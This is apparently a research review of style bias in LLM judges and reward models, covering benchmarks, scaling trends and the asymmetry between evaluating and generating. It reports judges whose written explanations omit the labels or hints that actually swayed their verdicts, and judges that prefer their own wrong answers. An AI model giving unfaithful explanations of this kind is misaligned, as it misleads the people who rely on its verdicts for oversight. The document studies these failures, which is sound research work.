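The published formula for SBI also subtracts the score of a plain version from both terms, but the two subtractions cancel. An ideal judge would have an SBI of 0, an SRR of 1 and an AWR of 1. A judge that gave every idea the same score would also have an SBI of 0, but its SRR and AWR would be 0 because ties count as failures.

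When four general-purpose judges scored the ideas directly, they averaged an SBI of 0.566, an SRR of 0.504 and an AWR of 0.554. They were sensitive to style and often failed to score the stronger idea higher. Some of the SBI may not be bias, because clarity was the most affected score and a wordier version may really be less clear. Human annotators judged about nine in ten of the style-only rewrites to be equal in quality to the original.

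Each judge scored the ideas without any background literature, with literature from the same field and with papers retrieved for the particular idea. These are the averages over the three settings:

| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR (higher is better) | AWR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
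| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Qwen3.5-27B was less than half as sensitive to style as the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but it recognised the stronger idea much less often. Style sensitivity alone would make the larger model look like the better judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same trade-off when it received papers retrieved for each idea. Its SBI fell from 0.487 to 0.202, and its SRR fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The most extreme case was OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review papers, which had an SBI of 0.078 with literature from the same field, but an SRR and AWR of exactly zero.

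The larger Qwen model may have detected differences that its scores did not reflect. When Ji and colleagues prompted it to consider the influence of style before scoring, its average SRR rose from 0.46 to 0.73, while its SBI rose from 0.28 to 0.46. Coarse scoring could explain both low values in the table, since the scores of a judge that rates many ideas the same vary little with either style or substance. Having the model choose between two versions would help to settle this.

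SciStyleBench also shows that trying to remove bias can cause over-correction. Ji and colleagues had a language model describe the style of each text and tell the judge how to control for it. The four judges' average AWR rose to 0.853, but their SBI also rose, to 0.999. For Qwen3.5-4B, the AWR reached 1.000 while the SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50. In the AWR pairs, the weaker idea always has the persuasive wording, so a judge can win all of them by penalising that wording. A smaller model trained to supply the style descriptions did better, with averages of 0.501 for SBI, 0.759 for SRR and 0.899 for AWR. It helped mostly by improving recognition of substance, and sensitivity to style fell only slightly.

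### Explanations that leave out the cue

An LLM judge's explanation may not reveal whether substance decided its verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, adding invented labels about who had written each text or when. GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second answer to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 58% and 42%. In their explanations, neither judge ever gave a label as a reason, and both wrote instead about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

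*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels such as the author's education. On the factual questions, four of the six never mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but swapping the dates still changed the first answer's share of wins by 37 and 32 percentage points. On the stories, the same swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, though its explanations never mentioned the dates. A cue can evidently influence a judge whether or not the judge mentions it.

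These labels are part of the surrounding prompt, not style cues. With 100 pairs per test, the smaller shifts could also be chance. The prompt in the 2025 study asked the judge to choose before giving a reason, so the written reason could not have shaped the verdict. A judge that reasons first might explain its choice more accurately. However, the 2025 paper cites earlier work in which reasoning models often followed a hidden hint and rarely mentioned it.

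Newer judges may mention at least some cues more often in their explanations. In one example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted the claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, wrote that popularity does not measure accuracy, and chose the other answer. One example cannot show how common this is. For now, an explanation that discusses only substance is weak evidence that only substance mattered. Explanations are also unreliable for discovering cues that nobody has thought to test.

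### What the trend rests on

The trend rests on very few data points. Lukassen and colleagues' comparison includes only two judges from 2024, and the OpenAI series that Norman and colleagues analysed has three generations. Developers change several things at once between generations, so generations are not equal steps along a single scale of capability, and the next one may include a change unlike any in the data.

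Developers can also train against known biases. Researchers had described the effects of order and length by 2023, and order, the best-known bias of LLM judges, is the one that has almost disappeared. CALM's test items are public too, so recent models may have seen them in training. Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because CALM included tone and citations in 2024 and neither effect has shrunk since. But the effect of order could have shrunk because of targeted training, a general gain in discernment, or both. Testing judges on an unpublished cue would help separate these explanations, because a general gain should make newer judges less sensitive to it, while targeted training against other cues might not.

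Several tests have little room left to show improvement. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the labels on JudgeBench, missing about 13 of 350. On RewardBench, the seven best judges were within 2.7 points of one another in chance-corrected agreement. Where the labels are human preferences, disagreement between people sets a lower ceiling. Casu and colleagues had six annotators compare 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one who agreed less with the others than they did with one another. Each remaining annotator's chance-corrected agreement with the other four was between 0.30 and 0.41, and the best judge's agreement with these five was 0.32. A far more capable evaluator could not show its full ability on that test, and a much higher score might only mean that it predicted these annotators better.

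A fixed test also becomes easier as evaluators improve, while the work they judge in practice becomes harder to assess. Suppose a cue reverses 30% of close calls and 3% of confident verdicts, the rates reported above for typed decision models. If one comparison in ten is a close call and the rest are confident, the cue reverses about 6% of verdicts. If six in ten are close calls, it reverses about 19%. A newer evaluator might therefore look three times as robust on an old benchmark but be no more robust when judging outputs from models of its own generation.

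### Trends that reverse or break

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can happen when a wrong answer is a more probable continuation of the text than the right one. In one such task, called hindsight neglect, a model must say whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 has an expected value of −$89.50, so taking it is a mistake even if the person wins. The prompt gives examples with correct but misleading labels, and then a bet whose outcome conflicts with its expected value. Models began near chance and fell below it once their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations.

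More recent studies have found the same effect elsewhere. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. The study selected them because small models did better on them, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how models compare on a typical problem.

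Reasoning removes some of these failures. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared smaller and larger models that process images and text, and retested 375 cases of inverse scaling with step-by-step reasoning. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost, and 101 cases reversed, but the larger model still did clearly worse in 96. The paper suggests that larger models may be more susceptible to plausible wrong options. A persuasive but mistaken answer could mislead an evaluator in the same way, although none of these studies tested sensitivity to style.

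In U-shaped scaling, performance gets worse and then recovers, or an error shrinks and then grows. The judges' reaction to padding on the better answer shrank and then grew. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and the judges of 2026 penalise it. The preference moved steadily from reward to penalty and was near zero with GPT-4o, so someone who had tested only the first two models would have thought the bias was disappearing.

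*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks to test whether a model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, also predicted its performance on the task. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest it declined, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on which models were included. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with a narrow range of losses but a visible one across a wider range. Similarly, two or three generations of LLM judges could show no trend where a longer series would reveal one.

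*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) improved forecasts of model accuracy by training a neural network on past accuracy curves instead of assuming a formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked on model families it wasn't trained on. All the data came from existing open models, though, so the result doesn't show how well the method forecasts far more capable models.

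The most encouraging evidence is in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted a curve for the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training computation do not exceed. They then tested the curve on models from the next period. On four benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was difficult mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding the curve.

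But each of these forecasts reached only about three months ahead. Zhang and colleagues also checked only amounts of computation that occurred in both periods, to avoid extrapolation. Their results support short-range forecasts of well-measured abilities. The apparent ceiling for mathematics moved as training methods changed, and the lowest level that a style bias can reach might move too.

### Two curves with different end points

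An example with invented numbers shows how little a few generations reveal about the end of a trend. Let b be the share of verdicts that a cue changes and g the number of generations since the first measurement. Two possible curves are

b₁(g) = 0.40 × 0.5^g

b₂(g) = 0.08 + 0.32 × 0.4^g

The first halves with every generation and approaches zero. The second falls quickly at first but never goes below 0.08, its residual style weight.

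| Generation g | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

If each measurement has an error of up to 0.04, measurements from the first three generations are too imprecise to distinguish the two curves. Five generations after the first, one evaluator changes 1 verdict in 100 and the other changes 8. An error of 0.04 is realistic, since many of the 95% intervals in Lukassen and colleagues' tests extend about that far on either side of the estimate.

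Estimating the end point directly does not help. Both curves have the form c + a × r^g, where c is the end point, and three measurements b(0), b(1) and b(2) determine it:

c = (b(0) × b(2) − b(1)²) / (b(0) + b(2) − 2 × b(1))

Measurements of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 give c = 0. Changing the last one to 0.14 gives c = 0.11, and changing it to 0.06 gives c = −0.27, which is impossible for a share of verdicts. An error of 0.04 in a single measurement can make a bias that will vanish look substantial and permanent. The curve passes exactly through all three points in each case, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its form is right.

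About seven times as many comparisons would reduce the error from 0.04 to 0.015, which would separate these two curves at g = 2. That would not rule out a curve with an end point of 0.02, and no number of comparisons can show whether the next generation will follow the same curve. Choosing between end points requires knowing what causes the sensitivity to style, such as whether evaluators use style to fill gaps in their knowledge or have learned to value it.

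### Testing evaluators on work that no human can grade

An evaluator far more capable than people will have to judge some work that people cannot grade. For that work, agreement with human verdicts is no longer a useful test of the evaluator, so the correct answers must come from another source.

One option is to plant a flaw in a copy of a text. If the flaw certainly makes the copy worse, nobody has to grade the original. SciStyleBench's hollow and flawed versions work this way, as does CALM's fallacy oversight test, but CALM's flaws are too crude to test strong evaluators. CALM told GPT-4-Turbo to make the reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible, and one result uses unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale to calculate the price of a pen. A harder test could remove a necessary condition from a proof or a control group from an experiment.

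The sound copy should receive a harmless edit of similar size, so that the evaluator can't succeed just by spotting signs of editing. Researchers could then test four conditions: a style cue on neither copy, on the sound copy only, on the flawed copy only, and on both. An evaluator that relies on substance should be about equally accurate in all four. If it does well when only the flawed copy has the cue and badly when only the sound copy has it, it is over-correcting for style. The method still depends on people or models that can plant a subtle flaw and be sure it matters, and planted flaws may differ from those a capable policy produces.

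Mathematical proofs can be labeled correct without relying on a reader's ability. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof, however long, only if every step follows by its rules. Researchers could give an evaluator a checked proof rewritten in ordinary language and a copy with one false step, and vary how confident each one sounds, its layout and its citations. The evaluator should not have access to the proof assistant during the test, because it could then pass without judging the text.

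The proof-checking program also rejects sound arguments that leave out a detail, so a rejected formal proof is not enough to label an argument as wrong. A computer-checked counterexample to the altered step would be a better basis for labeling the damaged copy. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means the same as the prose, because the program does not check this. Good results would show that an evaluator can judge substance over style in mathematics, and perhaps in similar technical work, but it might still rely on style when it judges advice.

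Later events can supply labels for forecasts and proposed experiments. The evaluator reads a case for a prediction and gives a probability that it will come true, and researchers store the answer until the outcome is known. If pᵢ is the probability for prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 when the prediction comes true and 0 when it does not, the Brier score over N predictions is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

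A lower Brier score is better, and an evaluator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Researchers could present each case twice with the same evidence, once in cautious language and once in confident language. A difference between the two Brier scores would show that the wording had made the probabilities less accurate, whereas a perturbation test shows only that they changed.

This test needs many predictions, because a well-supported one can fail by chance. Judging a prediction by its single outcome would repeat the mistake in the hindsight neglect task. The evaluator's training data must also end before the outcomes are known, or the evaluator may remember them. The test is also slow. If a plan's effects take decades to appear, the outcome would be known long after the evaluation was needed.

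## Why might greater capability bring expert-like discernment?

According to the argument from discernment, weak evaluators react to style because length, headings and a confident tone are easy to detect, and good answers tend to have more of them than bad ones. An evaluator that cannot follow a proof can therefore beat chance by choosing the answer that looks more careful. Once an evaluator can follow the proof and find the false step, the look of the answer adds almost no information. Relying on it then mainly produces mistakes, so further training or reasoning should weaken the habit.

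### How a shortcut loses its use

Machine-learning researchers call such a habit a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) uses the term for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A well-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them and misses a cow on a beach. An evaluator that favours longer answers can fail in the same way when it compares a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one.

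A simple statistical model shows why the shortcut should fade. Let q be the true difference in quality between two answers, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator has two noisy measurements of q. One, x, comes from reading the substance and has error variance v_x. The other, y, comes from style and has error variance v_y. If the errors are normal and independent, the best estimate of q is

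q̂ = (x/v_x + y/v_y) / (1 + 1/v_x + 1/v_y)

and the weight on style is

w = (1/v_y) / (1 + 1/v_x + 1/v_y)

Suppose v_y = 4. If the evaluator's reading of substance is equally unreliable (v_x = 4), it should give style and that reading a weight of 0.17 each. With v_x = 0.25, the weight on style falls to 0.05 and the weight on substance rises to 0.76. With v_x = 0.01, the weight on style is about 0.002. The weight on style falls because the evaluator has better information about substance, so nobody has to correct it for liking long answers.

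The model also implies that style should matter more on harder material, where v_x is larger, and Norman and colleagues found something similar for the order of the answers. But with independent errors the weight on style never drops below zero, so the model cannot explain why the judges of 2026 mark answers down for padding or a citation. It also assumes that training rewards accurate estimates of quality. If the training labels are biased towards style, some weight on style remains optimal however well the evaluator reads.

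### WorldPM and the shorter answer

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that scale weakens the shortcut. It trained preference models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, each for one pass over about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair answers the same question, and the answer with more net votes counts as preferred. In smaller trials with 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3%, so what the model learned from the votes was not tied to one subject.

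Wang, Lin and colleagues then tested the models on pairs from other sources. In three adversarial tests, the worse answer reads well but contains a factual error, leaves something out or misses the point of the question. The measure was the loss, which is high when the model gives the better answer a low probability of being preferred. On all three tests and at every model size, the loss L fell with the number of training pairs D roughly as a power law:

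L(D) = a × D^(−b)

Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage. If the exponent b were 0.1, each doubling would cut it by about 7%. Wang, Lin and colleagues infer that preference models may favor polished but faulty answers because they have too little training data. The curve includes no minimum loss, though a small one would be hard to detect over this range.

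Larger models improved on more of the six tests with objectively correct answers, which covered programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions. The smallest model improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest improved on all six. We would expect this pattern if the discernment argument is right, because a model must be able to recognise a correct answer before more examples of correct answers can help it. However, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier part of the curve.

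The clearest sign that models come to rely less on length is how their accuracy changed during training. Wang, Lin and colleagues divided held-out StackExchange pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the model chose correctly in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Always choosing the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so even the early model used more than length. But it favoured longer answers, and almost all of its later improvement came from pairs where the shorter answer had won.

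They measured the lean with the phi coefficient, φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. When the two answers appear in random order, φ between choice and length is simply the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen minus the share in which the shorter one is. Suppose voters preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs, so their φ is 0.20. A model with the early accuracies would choose the longer answer in

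0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.66

of the pairs, for a φ of 0.33. If its accuracy on the other group rose from 57% to 67%, φ would fall to 0.25. In the actual data, the models' choices correlated with length and markdown more strongly than the votes did, and the correlation tended to fall towards the human level as data and model size grew.

That level is above zero because voters gave longer answers more votes, partly for good reason, since a longer answer often reflects more work. A model that predicted every vote correctly would have exactly the voters' correlation with length, including any part that was only taste. WorldPM therefore shows larger models losing the *extra* reliance on style that came from their own limits. Whether they inherit the voters' own reliance on style is a separate question.

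On the subjective tests, by contrast, more training data did not reduce the loss, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion one. These tests used choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, by trained annotators in a dataset called HelpSteer2, and by GPT-4. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that their models and the labels conflicted over style. The models had become more neutral towards length, while some of the people and models that produced the labels had not. To check, they added length and three kinds of markdown to the prediction as separate terms, so that a model was no longer penalized for disagreeing with the labels about these. The larger model then beat the smaller one on the human labels, though not quite on GPT-4's.

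But this correction hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where more data did not help either, so a conflict over length and markdown cannot explain the missing trend there. The labels may be too noisy, the annotators may have cared about something that forum voters did not, or the models may not have become better at judging what makes an open-ended answer good. Wang, Lin and colleagues leave the cause open. The question matters a great deal for extrapolation, because AI feedback is most needed on open-ended tasks.

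Later training can also undo some of the gain. WorldPM was right on about 90% of the pairs with inserted factual errors. After fine-tuning on three smaller preference datasets, the 72-billion-parameter version scored between 79% and 85%, even with style controlled. Developers normally train preference models on data more like these datasets than like 15 million forum votes.

### Does a better solver make a better judge?

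LLMs that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging answers to it in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 11 models on mathematics problems (MATH500), factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Each model compared its own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders and without writing any reasoning. The correlation between a model's accuracy at the task and its accuracy in judging pairs with exactly one correct answer was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B judged 54% of these pairs correctly and Qwen2.5-72B judged 92% correctly.

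These correlations overstate the link between capability and discernment, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. A good solver could score well as a judge without any discernment by choosing its own answer every time, since that answer is usually correct.

When a judge's own answer is wrong and the other answer is right, Chen and colleagues call a preference for the wrong one harmful self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B, the best judge overall, showed it in 86% of such pairs on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, showed it in 30% and 48%. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more likely to prefer it to the right answer.

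The 86% average over the seven opponents probably exaggerates the problem. The rate was 100% against each of five opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The five include very small models, which will seldom be right where Qwen2.5-72B is wrong, so some of the 100% rates may come from only a few pairs. Even so, a judge that prefers its own wrong answer in about half of the cases against the strongest opponents has little discernment where it needs it most. The cause may be misunderstanding rather than style, since a model that misunderstood a problem when solving it is likely to misunderstand it again when judging. Familiar wording could add to the effect, and the experiment does not separate the two.

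Writing out reasoning before the verdict helped. The table gives the percentage of harmful self-preference on MATH500 for the five models that Chen and colleagues tested at all three levels of reasoning. The last column covers related models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

| Model | No reasoning | Ordinary reasoning | Long reasoning (R1 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 23 | 15 |
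| Llama-3.3-70B | 34 | 21 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71 | 56 | 35 |

The reduction is large, but the R1 versions differ from the originals in training as well as in reasoning length. It was smaller for some models on MMLU, where the figure for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 48% to 40%. Chen and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-72B with long reasoning, so it is unknown how much of the 86% would remain.

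*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided the problem of models judging their own answers by having 15 models judge answers from all 15. Overall, judging still improved almost linearly with solving ability, but the relation depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving and judging ability was above 0.9. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which a judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing) levelled off at about 0.65. On hard questions of knowledge and reasoning, it hardly rose with solving ability.

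"Hard" here means that few of these 15 models could solve the problem, so a far more capable judge might find the same problems easy and judge answers to them well. Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe how the judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were judging. On hard problems, 39% of the verdicts that rejected a correct answer involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Judging substance this way requires much of the ability needed to solve the problem, so it should improve as that ability does.

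Wrong answers were also harder to detect when stronger models wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones carried an early mistake consistently through a well-organised solution. The judge seems to have used coherence as a sign of correctness. This shortcut is more sophisticated than counting words, but it works only when wrong answers are incoherent.

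Capability made a much greater difference in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from three leading models of 2025, and mathematically trained annotators marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. Weak judges accepted almost everything. The reported scores imply that GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of the incorrect steps and GPT-5 about 79%, while both accepted well over 90% of the correct ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input, and the judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step even though it only looked like a proof. Longer reasoning also helped, raising the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 on a scale of 100. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements barely improved the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

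Among newer systems too, more capable models tend to be better judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared the judging accuracy of 12 decision models with their scores on a general leaderboard that contains no judging task. The correlation was 0.96, or 0.89 without three models whose listed versions differed from the tested ones. One of the three judging benchmarks was LLMBar, which includes wrong answers that are superficially appealing. However, a high average can hide a weakness in judging substance. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents and found that even the best overall, GPT-5.3-codex, scored only 54.5% on the agents' use of tools and 47.5% on their final reports. Several leading models could recognise a badly formed tool call but had much more trouble noticing that the evidence did not support a claim. An evaluator needs that second skill to tell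 whether a citation supports a claim or only makes it look supported.

### What human experts do

The standard example of discernment that grows with knowledge comes from psychology. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle they would use to solve them, such as the conservation of energy, so they could separate two inclined-plane problems that a novice would put together.

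This resembles what the discernment argument expects of evaluators, but the task was easier because nothing in a textbook problem is there to persuade the reader. According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, people who are able and motivated to think about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while others rely on peripheral cues such as the speaker's expertise. In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students that their university might introduce a new final examination. Students who expected it to affect them responded mostly to the strength of the arguments for it, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mostly to whether the proposal came from a prestigious commission or a school class.

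In this theory, greater capability corresponds to ability, not motivation. An AI evaluator has no motivation in the human sense, but something has to make it use its ability, such as an instruction to check the answer, enough room to reason or a training reward for being right. Chen and colleagues' judges at first had to answer with a single label, and they showed less self-preference when they could reason. Some apparently poor discernment may therefore come from a set-up that leaves the evaluator's ability unused.

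Able people can still rate an empty performance highly. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to speak on mathematical game theory in medical education. "Dr. Fox" was charming and authoritative, but his talk was full of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks. The 55 listeners, mostly educators and mental-health professionals, rated it favourably. However, they were not experts in game theory, and they heard no sound lecture for comparison. The result suggests that skilled judges can be misled outside their own field, where a general-purpose evaluator will sometimes have to work.

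Studies of peer review are harder to dismiss, since the reviewers work in the field. Huber and colleagues (*Nobel and Novice*, 2022) sent reviewers the same finance manuscript but varied which author's name they saw, if any. When the only visible author was a Nobel laureate, 23% of the reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no author was named and 65% when the only visible author was a little-known researcher. In an older study, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. This is weaker evidence than Huber and colleagues' result, because the journals rejected most submissions anyway and the study had no control group.

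An author's name is not a style cue, but these studies show that expertise does not remove every irrelevant influence. Experts can still be swayed when the merits are uncertain, as they usually are for new research. The analogy may also lead us to underestimate AI evaluators. The 2026 judges hardly reacted to a strong model's name, but the comparison with peer review is loose because they were told to ignore names and the differences in quality were clearer.

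In direct comparisons, current judges can come close to experts. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when judging AI agents that operate a computer, correctly identified the subgoal of a step 97.0% of the time, compared with 98.4% for humans. Larger models in the same family generally did better, but the gains levelled off. More reasoning made the judges overestimate the feasibility of tasks, which the paper suggests may be more subjective to judge.

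The gap is wider where professionals rely on judgement. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), an LLM judge gave AI-written financial work higher marks than human experts did, even with a detailed rubric. The rubric raised the judge's correlation with the experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, so the people who wrote it supplied much of the judge's discernment. In *EuroExec* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Pro scored answers to executive decision tasks. Its scores correlated more strongly with human scores than the human evaluators' scores did with one another, but it rated the best models too high and the worst too low. The paper attributes the strong correlation to this exaggerated spread.

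Agreement among judges does not show expertise. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 29 raters of Thai bar-exam essays, three of them certified examiners. Claude 4.6 Opus had the highest average correlation with the other raters, at 0.73, and an open model with 26 billion parameters came second, at 0.71. The examiners' averages were 0.39, 0.51 and 0.55. Most of the raters were AI judges, so a high average mainly means that a judge agrees with other AI judges. The size of an AI judge did not determine which examiner it agreed with most.

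### Is evaluation easier than generation?

The discernment argument is stronger if evaluating an answer takes less ability than producing it, because an evaluator could then judge substance well before it could write equally good answers. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made this one of two assumptions behind their plan to train AI systems with learned reward models. They claimed it only for "many tasks" and noted that a bare yes-or-no answer is as hard to check as to produce. They argued that asking for an explanation restores the advantage, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. But an explanation also gives a wrong answer much more room to sound convincing, which is a problem if the evaluator is sensitive to style.

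Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, since a solver has to find a good candidate among many, while a checker is given one. The formal version is the question of whether P equals NP, and most computer scientists believe that some problems whose solutions are quick to check cannot be solved quickly. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture does not show that most tasks are easier to check than to solve. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program does. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds that where no exact check exists, the verifier's judgement is only approximate, so choosing by it improves quality on average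 but does not guarantee a good choice.

Leike defended the claim more fully in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, with examples from sport, consumer products, employment and research. The most relevant is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.39. Two committees could also agree because they like the same polished writing, so agreement doesn't establish that they recognised substance.

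The evidence from AI models is favourable but weaker than it first appears. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own olympiad solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. But a judge that accepted every step without checking would still be right about all the correct ones, so the two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows that the models caught some of their own errors, but not that they could evaluate solutions to problems well beyond their ability to solve.

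The advantage also varies with the kind of knowledge involved. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap, as in sudoku, from a factual one, which is like recognising a name on a list without being able to recall it. Greater capability could help an evaluator with either. An evaluator also needs a standard before it can check anything, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a standard is generation, while applying one is judgement. To notice what an answer leaves out, an evaluator must first work out what a complete answer would contain. If it has not done so, a long, well-organised answer may look complete.

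In his essay, Leike concedes that some things are easier to produce than to evaluate, as when signing your own name is easier than checking a signature. Where buyers can't assess a product, as with nutritional supplements, poor products flood the market. Leike also warns that evaluation may be much harder when somebody has designed the input to deceive, and that rewriting a piece of code can be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. One remedy, from Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, is to have another model point out possible bugs, because confirming a bug is easier than finding it.

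A commenter in an online discussion of Leike's plan, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, argued that evaluation loses its advantage in the case that matters most in training, when the reviewer's approval becomes the target. Selecting work because it looks promising to a reviewer also selects work that fools the reviewer. The results for WorldPM, Chen and colleagues' judges and GPT-5 on olympiad proofs don't answer this objection, because the models that wrote the judged work had not learned from those evaluators' scores.

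## If the sensitivity comes from human preferences, will scale remove it?

Preference models learn to predict which answer people chose, and people sometimes choose the worse answer because it looks better. According to the argument from inheritance, a more capable model will predict those mistaken choices more accurately too, so scale alone won't remove its sensitivity to style.

### What a perfect predictor of choices learns

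Suppose that people choose between answers A and B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a × q + b × s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here q is A's lead in quality, s is its lead in style, and a and b are the weights people give to each. Let a = 1 and b = 0.4. If A is behind by 0.5 on quality but ahead by 2 on style, then aq + bs = −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and people prefer A 57% of the time. A model that gave style no weight would predict 38%, and training would push that prediction toward 57%. The model that best fits people's choices has b = 0.4, however much data and computing power went into it.

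A perfect preference model scores A 0.3 higher than B, so an evaluator that picks the higher score picks the worse answer every time, even though people in this example are nearly split. The residual style weight here is b/a = 0.4. At that weight, if q and s each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because better answers often look better too, the evaluator picks the worse answer in about 9% of all pairs.

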